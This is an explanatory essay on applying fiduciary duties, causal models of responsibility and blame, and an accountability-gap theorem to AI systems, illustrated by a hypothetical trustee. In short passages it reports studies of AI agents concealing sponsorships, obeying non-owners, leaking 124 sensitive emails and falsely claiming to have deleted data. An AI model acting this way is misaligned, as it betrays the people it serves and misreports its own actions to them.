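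3. Assess the beneficiaries' best interests.
4. Combine those interests if there are several beneficiaries.
5. Check that the system is loyal to those interests.
6. Check that it meets the standard of care for that context.

The order of the steps matters because nobody can test a system for loyalty before settling whom it should serve and what is good for them. Benthall and Shekman warn that, while the law is unsettled, following the steps is "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for compliance.

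### Whose interests count, and what they are

In the first step, the designer lists the purposes, roles and rules of the setting. In Pryce's case, the roles are clear and trust law supplies most of the rules, but the purpose may be unclear. If the deed says only that the money is for the children's benefit, someone has to decide whether her brother meant it to pay for their education or to last them for life, which can't be determined from the trading records.

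The second step is easy to get wrong because most systems serve whoever operates them. Benthall and Shekman give the example of a medical AI that follows instructions from the staff who operate it but serves the patients' interests. Here, Pryce corresponds to the staff and the children to the patients.

The third step is harder. A designer could try to learn people's interests from data, but each source of data has problems:

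- *Behaviour.* Many different goals can explain the same choices, and irrational choices make the goals harder still to identify. People often need a fiduciary precisely because they can't act in their own best interest.
- *Stated preferences.* People's answers change with the wording of the question, for example when it describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain.
- *Well-being.* Surveys and health measures may reveal little about what someone needs from a trust.

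The law sometimes makes a duty easier to turn into a testable requirement. Benthall and Shekman read the prudent investor rule as requiring a trustee to maximise returns after allowing for risk, so the designer need not measure anybody's happiness. A program can work with that goal, but the rule gives little guidance on how to divide the money.

### When one beneficiary wants income and the other wants growth

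Suppose that under the deed, the older child, Nora, receives the fund's income for ten years, and her brother, Theo, then receives the whole fund. Nora has started university and wants as much income as possible, while Theo wants the fund to grow. The software offers Pryce three plans, all with the same risk and an expected total return of 6% a year.

| Plan | Paid to Nora each year | Growth each year | Nora's total over ten years | Theo's fund at the end |
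|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6% of the fund | 0% | $6.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Balanced | 3% of the fund | 3% | $3.4 million | $13.4 million |
| Growth | 1% of the fund | 5% | $1.3 million | $16.3 million |

The prudent investor rule, as Benthall and Shekman describe it, gives no basis for choosing between these plans because their risk and return are identical. The designer therefore has to combine the children's interests, which is the fourth step.

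One method is to add up what both children receive and pick the plan with the highest total. Since Nora's money arrives earlier, the program also needs to know how much less a later dollar is worth. Benthall and Shekman use a standard equation for decisions over time:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β E(V(s′)) ]

Here V(s) is the value of the present situation, r(s, a) is the immediate reward from taking action a, and E(V(s′)) is the expected value of the next situation. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.95, a dollar next year counts as 95 cents today.

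If the program gives both children equal weight, the outcome of the dispute depends on β. With payments at the end of each year, all three plans are worth $10 million today when β is 1/1.06, or about 0.943. The growth plan is worth the most if β is 0.95, and the income plan if it is 0.93. A designer who left β at the software's default of 0.95 would have favoured Theo by several million dollars, perhaps without noticing.

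Asking the children wouldn't settle the right value of β. Benthall and Shekman point out that people discount inconsistently, and mind waiting from today to tomorrow much more than waiting one extra day a year from now. They cite a suggestion that a fiduciary should correct for such impatience. Here that would mean a higher β, which takes money from Nora and gives it to Theo, though the suggestion may be good advice for a person saving for her own retirement.

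Voting is also difficult because, under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings must let one person dictate the result, limit the result to two options, or give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Benthall and Shekman suggest assessing interests separately so that beneficiaries cannot manipulate the outcome through what they report, but the designer then faces the problems of the third step again.

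They also consider leaving some options unranked. A program could discard any plan that is worse than another plan for one child and no better for the other. This rule would eliminate none of the three plans, so the program would return all three to Pryce.

The law imposes a duty of impartiality on Pryce. She need not treat Nora and Theo equally, but her choice must not reflect self-interest or favouritism, and Benthall and Shekman would have her look to the purpose of the trust. Two careful trustees could therefore choose different plans and both comply, so a test that accepted only one plan would misstate the duty.

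A program could still look for improper reasons. If Pryce's annual fee is 0.5% of the fund, the growth plan would raise it from $50,000 to about $81,000 by the end of the tenth year. The program could flag this conflict, but a court would have to decide whether it influenced her. If the deed let her pay Nora out of capital, she could choose the investments first and divide the money separately, but she would still have to decide how much each child should get.

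### Testing for loyalty and care

For the fifth step, Benthall and Shekman combine a general duty not to act against the beneficiaries' interests with specific rules, such as a requirement to disclose conflicts. Specific rules are easier to test. For example, a tester could run Pryce's system twice on the same portfolio, changing only whether a certain broker pays her a commission. The system fails if it sends that broker more trades when the commission is paid.

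*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, reports that Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how 23 language models made commercial recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when the operator instructed them to.

Such tests catch only the conflicts that someone anticipated. Nay illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI financial adviser. Its client first tells it to maximise her wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. The designers then tell it to maximise the chance that she retires with a comfortable minimum. Her assets end up worth a lot on paper, but selling them would destroy most of their value. In the third version, the client adds "serve as a fiduciary to me". Nay hopes that a legal standard, which courts have applied to thousands of situations, will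 convey what the client forgot to mention.

For the sixth step, care, Benthall and Shekman focus on inductive bias, the assumptions a model falls back on when its data are uninformative. They use a ratio from Bayesian statistics, which fits into this formula:

odds after seeing the data = odds before × P(D | h = 1) / P(D | h = 0)

Training data barely affect a model's estimate of whether a bond will default if the data are about equally likely either way. For a rare type of bond, the data might be only 1.1 times as likely if the bond will default as if it won't. A model that starts with a 2% chance of default then ends at 2.2%, and one that starts at 10% ends at 10.9%. The vendor's starting assumption could therefore determine whether the trust buys the bond. A tester could vary that assumption and record how much the trades change, but someone would have to judge how much change a prudent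 trustee could accept.

A system can also pass every test but fall short because its designer measured the wrong thing. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company whose lawyers argue that it served its users well because they spent a lot of time on the site. If research showed that the site was addictive, a court might find the company negligent for treating time spent as a measure of users' interests.

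### Whether language models recognise a breach

Nay's third instruction works only if the model knows what a fiduciary is. To test whether it does, he obtained more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most extensively.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model then broke each opinion into steps. Each step described the circumstances, what the alleged fiduciary did, and whether the court's view of that conduct was positive, negative or unsure. Nay also had the model screen the results for relevance, which left just over 500 opinions with a median of seven steps each.

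He gave three models the circumstances and the action and asked them to predict the court's view. He scored only steps labeled positive or negative, so a model that always answered "positive" or always answered "negative" would have scored about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model reported confidence above 50 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | No confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
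| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

The lowest score was worse than guessing, perhaps because the models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct. Nay concluded that models' understanding of legal standards would probably keep improving.

The labels are the main weakness, because the model that wrote them also got the highest score and paralegals had not yet finished checking them. Nay's sample from a case about M&T Bank's retirement plan shows two more problems. One action reads "M&T Bank failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the correct answer is "negative", which anyone could guess from the word "failed" without knowing any law. The circumstances also state only that the plaintiffs "allege" a breach. Courts often assume allegations are true when deciding whether a suit can continue, as in *Marchand*, so a negative label may not mean a court found a breach.

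These models are now several generations old, so their scores can't be used to predict how a current model would perform. Cheong and colleagues also cite newer studies of conduct, which matters more for a trustee. In one, Shapira and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that correctly concluded it should consult its owner before obeying someone else's request about files, then obeyed anyway. Recognising a duty is therefore weak evidence that a system will comply with it.

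Consistency is another problem. Rabanser and colleagues (2026) evaluated 14 leading agents and found that reliability had improved less than accuracy over 18 months. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. One successful run of the broker test would therefore prove little. If Pryce's system faced 200 conflicts a year and handled 95% of them correctly, it would mishandle about ten.

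### Who owes the duty

Benthall and Shekman start from the operator's existing duties, so in their procedure Pryce owes the duty and uses the software to fulfill it. Other writers argue that AI systems create new duties.

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers are fiduciaries for people who use their AI assistants over long periods. A developer controls an assistant's behaviour, memory and updates, while users cannot see how the developer makes those choices and come to rely on the assistant. Lange accepts that control alone does not make a developer a fiduciary, since employers have discretion over their employees' interests without being their fiduciaries. The duty arises because the developer undertakes to act for the user, and it does so by designing an assistant that seems attentive and invites reliance. Companies that share control of an assistant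 also share the duties.

Lange would answer the objection that a friendly manner is not a promise by looking at what the assistant is for, how much users disclose to it and how long they are meant to use it. His argument is strongest for AI companions, which invite emotional reliance. He thinks a general assistant can also qualify if someone uses it for months and entrusts it with personal information.

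Lange's account covers four duties:

- *Loyalty.* The developer must not put its own interests above the user's.
- *Care.* It must look for harms that users can't detect themselves, such as growing dependence on the assistant.
- *Candour.* It must disclose important facts, including changes to the system.
- *Good faith.* It must use its power over the system only for purposes that users could reasonably expect.

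Good faith can rule out even well-meant changes. Suppose a developer makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them. Lange considers this a breach even if the developer announces the change in advance and expects to lose money, because users never authorised the developer to impose its own view of how they should use the assistant. He allows changes that the law or the safety of others requires.

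In Lange's view, a developer, like a trustee, can also breach the duty of loyalty without harming anyone. He wants developers to separate the teams that pursue engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, and to submit their training methods to independent review. A developer that can neither remove a conflict nor stop it from influencing decisions must stop the activity. Tests of the software alone could not show that a developer had done any of this.

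Marks places the duties on the deployer, the party that provides the system to a vulnerable user. Whether they exist depends on how the deployer markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how people rely on it. If Pryce gave Nora a chatbot to answer questions about the trust, and it presented itself as Nora's personal financial adviser, Pryce might owe her loyalty, care and confidentiality regarding that advice. A chatbot that only reported the fund's balance would be less likely to create these duties.

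Neither theory helps the children in the original example much, because they don't use the rebalancing software. They would still depend on Pryce's duty as trustee.

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" to identify problems with AI agents and does not examine whether it legally applies to them. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify what the agent may sell or how it may advertise, so a human agent would have to interpret it reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often. A tester can check this fairly easily by giving the system ambiguous instructions and counting how often it asks before acting.

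Kolt also wants AI agents to be loyal to broader social interests, not only to their users. For a trustee, this could conflict with the duty to put the beneficiaries first. If Pryce's system avoided tobacco shares for the public good and the children's returns fell, she would have to show that the deed or the law allowed the exclusion.

### Whether software can meet these duties

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents lack what fiduciary duties presuppose:

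- *Loyalty* presupposes that an agent acts for one party. Developers shape an AI agent through training and hidden instructions, and it can't reliably distinguish its user from a stranger. In one case, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent.
- *Disclosure* presupposes that an agent knows what it has done. One AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but they remained in the record of the current session.
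- *Care* presupposes a standard of competent conduct. Human professions have developed such standards through licensing and malpractice cases, while AI benchmarks only rank models.
- *Obedience* presupposes that an agent can follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones. AI agents often fail at both.

They add that the law relies on human agents' self-interest. Unlike a human broker, an AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose by being dishonest. Somebody therefore has to anticipate what a conscientious agent would do and build it into the system. This is a serious problem for the six-step procedure, because fiduciary duties exist partly to cover situations that nobody anticipated.

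Lange does not reply to this argument, but he avoids much of it by placing the duties on the developer. A company has assets and a reputation to lose, and it can investigate and disclose what its system did. Benthall and Shekman's operator can do the same. The objection is therefore strongest against treating the software itself as the fiduciary, which the common law already rules out.

If an AI agent can't reliably recognise its owner, a careful trustee who deploys it shouldn't let it both read emails from strangers and move money. However, Cheong and colleagues accept that the failures they describe could look different within a year.

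Their point about the number of companies involved is harder for Lange to answer. One company may train the model, another host it and a third write its instructions. Lange would divide the duties according to control, but an injured user may be unable to find out who controlled what. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to defendants who hold the relevant evidence, and imposing liability without fault for some harms.

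They also want companies to state plainly that their AI agents are not fiduciaries. Marks would not let a company escape the duty through boilerplate terms of service. The two positions are compatible if the statement is prominent enough to change what users reasonably expect. It would be hard for a first-day disclaimer to do that if an AI companion then behaves like a devoted friend for months. Lange doubts that sign-up warnings work even for an assistant's tendency to flatter, because users forget them or assume the current conversation is an exception.

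## Measuring responsibility and blame with causal models

Even if an injured user could find out which company controlled which part of an AI system, a court would still have to decide how responsible each company was for the harm. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) addresses part of that decision by defining a degree of responsibility and a degree of blame, each between 0 and 1. A program can calculate both from a description of what happened and what people believed.

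### A model of one bad sale

Their definitions start from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations stating how some variables depend on others. Suppose the vendor of Pryce's rebalancing system releases a faulty update. Pryce leaves the system running, and it sells the trust's bonds far too cheaply. Three variables are enough to describe this:

- F is 1 if the update is faulty and 0 if it isn't.
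- P is 1 if Pryce leaves the system running and 0 if she pauses it.
- L is 1 if the bad sale happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Factors outside the model, such as the vendor's testing and Pryce's habits, determine F and P. One equation determines L:

L = min(F, P)

The sale therefore happens only if the update is faulty and Pryce leaves the system running. The equation works in one direction. Changing P can change L, but if a broker cancelled the sale, that would not pause Pryce's system.

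To compute what would have happened if Pryce had paused the system, the program sets P to 0, leaves everything else unchanged and solves the equation again. Computer scientists call this an intervention. L becomes 0, so the sale depended on Pryce's choice. It also depended on the vendor's fault, since setting F to 0 has the same effect.

This simple test of causation fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused it. Chockler and Halpern use a definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, another computer scientist. Roughly, an act is a cause if some change to the other facts would have made the outcome depend on it.

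### Counting the changes

The degree of responsibility measures how large that change has to be. It is 0 if the act was not a cause. Otherwise it is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this act.

In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

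The same formula applies to approvals. Suppose Pryce's London investment firm lets a large trade proceed if either of two managers approves it, and both approve a bad one.

| Rule | Other changes needed (k) | Each manager's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Either approval is enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both approvals are necessary | 0 | 1 |

These degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a whole. Pryce and the vendor each have a degree of 1 for the bad sale, although only Pryce owes the children loyalty.

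A firm could exploit the formula by adding approvers. If any one of ten managers can approve a trade and all ten do, each manager's degree of responsibility is only 1/10. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the law often works differently. Under a standard principle of American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury, and the victim can sometimes recover the whole loss from either of them. Similarly, a trustee should not become less accountable because a second person also failed to object. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and it would have been, because the number measures how much the outcome depended on one act.

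A high degree can be equally misleading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a reviewer who handles 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day. If nothing happens without her approval, she has a degree of 1 for every harmful proposal she approves, although an eight-hour day gives her only 96 seconds to review each proposal. The book argues that accountability remains with the organisation. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an AI agent's principal and its reviewer, so there are no judgments to check the formula against.

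Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2^k as an alternative. Both versions give each of the two managers 1/2 when either approval is enough, but the alternative gives each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. He cites some evidence that people assign responsibility roughly as the original formula does, though later research suggests they also consider how many different changes would have made an act decisive. The ranking of two people is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

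### What the trustee believed and what she should have believed

So far the calculation has ignored what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern introduce beliefs through the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given her beliefs before she acts:

blame = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

A firing squad of ten marksmen illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame. One marksman has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. After they shoot, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought he had a one in ten chance of holding the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

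Suppose Pryce thought there was a 0.02 probability that the update was faulty. If she left the system running, her degree of responsibility would be 1 if the update was faulty and 0 if it wasn't, because then there would be no bad sale. However, she never opened the reports the vendor had sent her, which showed that 6 of its last 20 updates had caused pricing faults. Reading them would have raised her estimate to 0.30.

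- On her actual beliefs, her blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02.
- On the beliefs she ought to have had, it is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30.

A fiduciary definition must use 0.30, because the information condition covers what Pryce should have known. Company law similarly requires directors to arrange for reports to reach them. If the definition used 0.02, a trustee who read everything would appear more blameworthy than one who read nothing.

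The definition of blame leaves open which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, his degree of blame is 0 given his actual beliefs. A lawyer could argue that he should have known of the danger, because the medical literature documented it, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs he should have had, his degree of blame is high. Chockler and Halpern regard his actual beliefs as relevant to intent, and leave it to the lawyer to persuade the court that blame should be based on what he should have believed. Halpern later describes the definition as "agnostic" on this point, though he suggests that what someone should have believed may be more appropriate for liability.

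Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, are less neutral about which probabilities to use. They reject the person's own probabilities for a driver who has had several beers and sincerely believes he is unlikely to cause an accident, and for a doctor too lazy to read the warnings sent to him. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the literature.

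Pryce's actual beliefs still matter if she knew more than the reports contained. Suppose a friend at the vendor had told her privately that this update was probably faulty, and she put the chance at 0.60. Reducing her blame to 0.30 because the official reports indicated a lower risk would be absurd. A fiduciary definition should therefore use the probability a prudent person would have reached from everything Pryce knew and everything she had a duty to find out.

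A third option is to calculate blame from beliefs held after the event. If an investigation shows that the faulty update caused the sale, the probability becomes 1, and so does Pryce's blame. That figure would be wrong for judging her prudence, because trust law judges a trustee by the circumstances at the time, but it may be more useful for dividing up a loss. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, spraying a field with insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs him $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected harm from spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would have avoided it without the spraying, which suggests damages of $100.

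### The cost of avoiding harm

The degree of blame has a serious flaw as a test of prudence. Suppose Pryce invests the trust's cash in shares that have a 30% chance of losing money over the next year. Any loss would depend on her purchase, so her degree of blame for it is 0.30. This is the same as if she had ignored the reports about the update, even though buying shares may have been sensible. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and they accept that moral questions require both.

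Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the alternatives and what they would cost. To compare what someone did (a) with something else she could have done (a′), their definition first calculates how much more likely her choice made the harm:

δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′))

It then reduces this number if the alternative would have cost more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

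Here c is the expected cost of each action, and N is a number larger than any of these costs. The larger N is, the less an alternative's higher cost reduces the blame. The program repeats the comparison for every alternative and keeps the highest result.

Suppose leaving the system running costs nothing and carries a 30% chance of the bad sale, and Pryce had two alternatives.

| Alternative | Chance of the bad sale | Cost | Result if N is $100,000 | Result if N is $1 million |
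|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the system and test the update | 5% | $10,000 | 0.225 | 0.248 |
| Switch the system off and rebalance by hand | 0% | $40,000 | 0.180 | 0.288 |

Pryce's blameworthiness is 0.225 with the smaller N and 0.288 with the larger one. The larger N also changes her main failure under the definition from not testing the update to using the system at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation.

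The definition can give a more sensible result for the share purchase. If keeping the money in cash would have cost the trust $400,000 in expected growth and N is $500,000, her blameworthiness for a loss falls from 0.30 to 0.06. This works only if the modeler counts lost growth as a cost, which the definition largely leaves up to them.

For a fiduciary, it also matters whose costs count. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure cost by the preferences of the person who acts. Suppose a broker pays Pryce $30,000 in commission while the system is running, and she would lose it under either alternative. Counting that loss as a cost reduces her blameworthiness from 0.225 to 0.15 when N is $100,000, so a bribe would partly excuse her. A fiduciary version has to measure costs by the children's interests, with at most a limited allowance, set by the duty condition, for burdens that a trustee need not accept.

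Their separate definition of intention is more useful for detecting disloyalty. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to that outcome. Pryce intended to obtain the commission if she would have chosen another broker without it. They do not combine intention and blameworthiness into one score because they think it is unclear how to. Trust law would have little use for a combined score, since a trustee can breach the duty of loyalty without causing any loss.

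### When nobody could have prevented the harm alone

Judging people one at a time can overlook a group's failure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a result they call "disconcerting". In their example, fishermen all overfish until the stock collapses. If each had good reason to expect that the others would overfish anyway, each has very low blameworthiness, although together they could easily have prevented the collapse.

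The pharmacy chain could face a similar problem if its prescription system can be switched off only when the chief technology officer and the chief pharmacist both agree, and each is justifiably certain that the other will refuse. Neither could have switched it off alone, so each has a blameworthiness of 0 for the missed drug combinations.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first assign blameworthiness to the group and then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's blameworthiness when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. If the two officers have a blameworthiness of 0.8 together and none separately, whoever joins second adds the full 0.8, so each officer's share is 0.4. Friedenberg and Halpern show that this is the only method with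 certain desirable properties.

This is better than excusing both officers, but it may be more complicated than necessary. Each officer could also have reported the problem to the board, and the model left that option out. Once the model includes it, each officer is blameworthy to some degree even when judged alone.

### How hard the calculation is

A program can always compute these numbers for a finite model, but it may take a very long time because finding k can require searching through combinations of other changes. With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are more than a billion combinations.

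Computer scientists describe such difficulty with complexity classes. In NP, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. In Σ₂ᴾ, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a problem in NP. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Chockler and Halpern report the following results for the original definition of causation, where n is the size of the input.

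| Question | Every variable is yes-or-no | Variables can have more values |
|---|---|---|
| Was the act a cause? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| What is its degree of responsibility? | About log n queries to an NP solver | About log n queries to a Σ₂ᴾ solver |
| What is its degree of blame? | A batch of simultaneous queries to an NP solver | A batch of simultaneous queries to a Σ₂ᴾ solver |

Computing responsibility takes few queries because the program can keep halving the range of possible answers. With 1,000 variables, about ten queries are enough, though each one can still be extremely hard to answer.

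Halpern and Pearl's original definition of causation could count a man who loaded a gun that nobody fired as a cause of a death from a different gun, so they later revised it. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) shows that under the revised definition, restricting a model to yes-or-no variables no longer makes the problem of identifying causes easier. Deciding whether a single act was a cause is Σ₂ᴾ-complete with or without that restriction, and deciding whether several acts together were a cause belongs to a class that is thought to be harder still.

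Blameworthiness is easier to compute because the program only compares probabilities. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the computing time grows polynomially with the number of possible situations and actions. But the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain facts, so 30 yes-or-no facts can produce more than a billion situations.

Computational complexity would not matter in a dispute over Pryce's three variables, which anyone could resolve by hand. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* (Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, 2008) also identifies special cases in which computing responsibility is much easier and feasible in practice. Complexity could become an obstacle if a court wanted to analyse thousands of interacting AI agents, but in most cases agreeing on what to put into the program will be harder than running it.

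### Who supplies the model and the probabilities

Halpern accepts that there is not necessarily one right model, and that an act can be a cause in one model but not in an almost identical one. He considers this an advantage because the parties can then argue about which model better represents the world, as lawyers already do, rather than about the meaning of "cause".

Small choices in building a causal model can greatly change its result. In one of Halpern's examples, two factories discharge 15 and 13 units of waste, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. The smaller polluter is not a cause if the larger one could only discharge everything or nothing. It becomes a cause if the larger one could also have discharged 4 units, because those 4 units would cause injury with the smaller polluter's 13 but not without them. Its degree of responsibility rises from 0 to 1/2, although its own conduct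 is the same. Similarly, the result for an AI vendor could depend on whether Pryce could limit how much the system traded or could only switch it on or off.

The model of the two managers did not record whose approval arrived first. If the trade went through the moment one manager approved it, the other's approval an hour later had no effect, and a more detailed model would give the late manager a degree of responsibility of 0 instead of 1/2. Her lawyer would therefore want the model to include the timestamps. The clients' lawyer could reply that she breached her duty by approving a bad trade, whether or not her approval had any effect.

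Halpern also lets the modeler rank some situations as more normal than others, which brings legal norms into the calculation. The ranking can capture the rule that someone who carelessly spills petrol is not the legal cause of a fire if another person then lights it on purpose. The same reasoning might help Pryce if a criminal had tampered with the update. But Halpern concedes that a modeler could use the ranking to defeat any claim of causation, so whoever chooses it must be able to defend it.

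The probabilities are just as open to dispute. Halpern allows them to come from an agreed source such as a coin toss, from statistics, or from a person's own beliefs. Pryce's 0.30 came from the 6 faulty updates in 20, but her lawyer might point out that 4 of those faults affected features the trust never used, which leaves 2 in 20, or 0.10. The children's lawyer might count only the latest 5 updates, 2 of which were faulty, and argue for 0.40. The vendor may have test results that would settle the dispute, but it may also have good reason not to volunteer them.

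Establishing what someone actually believed is even harder. Halpern notes that companies and defendants often try to conceal what they knew, for example by deleting emails. A definition based on required beliefs is less vulnerable to this because it needs only the reports that Pryce should have read. But somebody must still decide which reports those were, since that decision is an input to the formula.

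Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect considerable disagreement about the probabilities and preferences of a "reasonable" person. They suggest studying what happens when the program uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For Pryce, the program could then give a degree of blame between 0.10 and 0.40. A court would still have to decide whether even 0.10 was more risk than a prudent trustee would have accepted without pausing the system.

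## A claimed proof that accountability fails above a level of autonomy

The calculations about Pryce's faulty update assume that somebody can bear responsibility for the bad sale. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that this can become impossible when people and highly autonomous AI systems influence one another in a loop. If they are right, even a perfectly drafted definition of fiduciary accountability would fail for some systems. But the proof has a gap that the paper's appendix does not close. The proof also concerns shares of responsibility that add up to a whole, and trust law does not hold people to account that way.

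### The responsibility gap

Tibebu and Shemtaga build on the "responsibility gap", a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias named in 2004. One of his examples, which Champagne (2025) recounts in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, is a lift that learns to shorten waiting times. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually perform well, but can't predict what it will do in a given situation. On this view, nobody can fairly blame the manufacturer for behaviour it could neither predict nor control, and blaming the lift would be pointless.

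Peter Königs, another philosopher, accepts that such gaps may exist but doubts that they matter. If a system causes harm because someone was negligent, reckless or malicious, that person is to blame no matter how autonomous the system is. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone took proper care. Trust law already allows for losses that occur despite proper care, since trustees do not guarantee the trust against every loss.

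Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition. Königs anticipated this and answered that, if the term is defined that way, there are no responsibility gaps, so this part of the dispute is largely about what the term means. Champagne's better argument is that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine does. However, he counts a machine as truly autonomous only if it has something like free will, which excludes a machine whose maker had some input into the particular act. A trustee who sets a program's limits and can switch it off is in a very different situation.

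Champagne also mentions that he and Ryan Tonkens had earlier argued that a person can accept blame in advance for what a robot does. A trustee does something similar by taking office.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is a set of problems, which Tibebu and Shemtaga list as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The theorem represents responsibility with a single number, even though Pryce could be free of culpability for a sale and still have to account for it to a court.

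### Measuring autonomy

Suppose Pryce adds a second AI system to the trust to measure the portfolio's risk. She sets the trading limits, the rebalancing system trades within them, the risk system reports on the result, and she uses the report to set new limits. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this a mixed feedback cycle, meaning a loop of influence that includes at least one person and at least one AI system. They use structural causal models to describe such groups of people and AI systems.

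They define four kinds of autonomy, but only two help determine whether a group is above the threshold in their theorem.

*Executive autonomy* is the probability that the system takes an action its supervisor would have been unlikely to choose. If the system has ten possible actions, an action is "unlikely" if the supervisor would choose it no more than 5% of the time. A rebalancing system that never asks Pryce's permission but always does what she would have done has an executive autonomy of 0, because the term measures disagreement with the supervisor rather than independence from her.

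*Epistemic autonomy* measures how little the system's beliefs have in common with its supervisor's:

epistemic autonomy = 1 − I / H

Here H is the entropy of the system's beliefs, which measures how uncertain an outsider would be about them. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the supervisor's beliefs would reduce that uncertainty. If H is 5 bits and knowing Pryce's beliefs would reduce it by 1 bit, the system's epistemic autonomy is 0.8.

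Multiplying the two gives the system's compound autonomy, so a system that scores 0.9 on both has a compound autonomy of 0.81. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive this formula by assuming that each system's behaviour is a mixture of doing what a person would want and acting on its own private information.

### Four axioms and a contradiction

Tibebu and Shemtaga give every person and AI system a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. They argue that a legitimate way of assigning the shares must satisfy four axioms:

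- *Attributability.* Anyone with a share must have had some causal effect on the outcome.
- *Foreseeability Bound.* Nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew when they acted.
- *Non-Vacuity.* At least one share must reach some minimum size. This rules out giving 100 participants 1% each and calling the result accountability.
- *Completeness.* The shares must add up to 1.

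Suppose the rebalancing system has a compound autonomy of 0.85 and the risk system 0.8. The proof uses the lower number and has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that only the three members of the loop can affect. By Attributability, everybody else has a share of 0.
2. Because of the systems' autonomy, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
3. By the Foreseeability Bound, each member's share is at most 0.2, so the three shares add up to at most 0.6.
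4. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, so at least 0.4 has no owner.

More generally, let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI system in a mixed cycle, and let |C| be the number of members in the smallest such cycle. The shares can add up to 1 only if |C| × (1 − Λ) is at least 1. The contradiction therefore appears when

Λ > 1 − 1/|C|

Tibebu and Shemtaga call the right-hand side the Accountability Horizon. It is 2/3 for Pryce's loop of three. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity, although Non-Vacuity can fail separately if the minimum share is large.

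| Members of the smallest loop | Threshold | Largest possible total when Λ is 0.8 | Share with no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0 |

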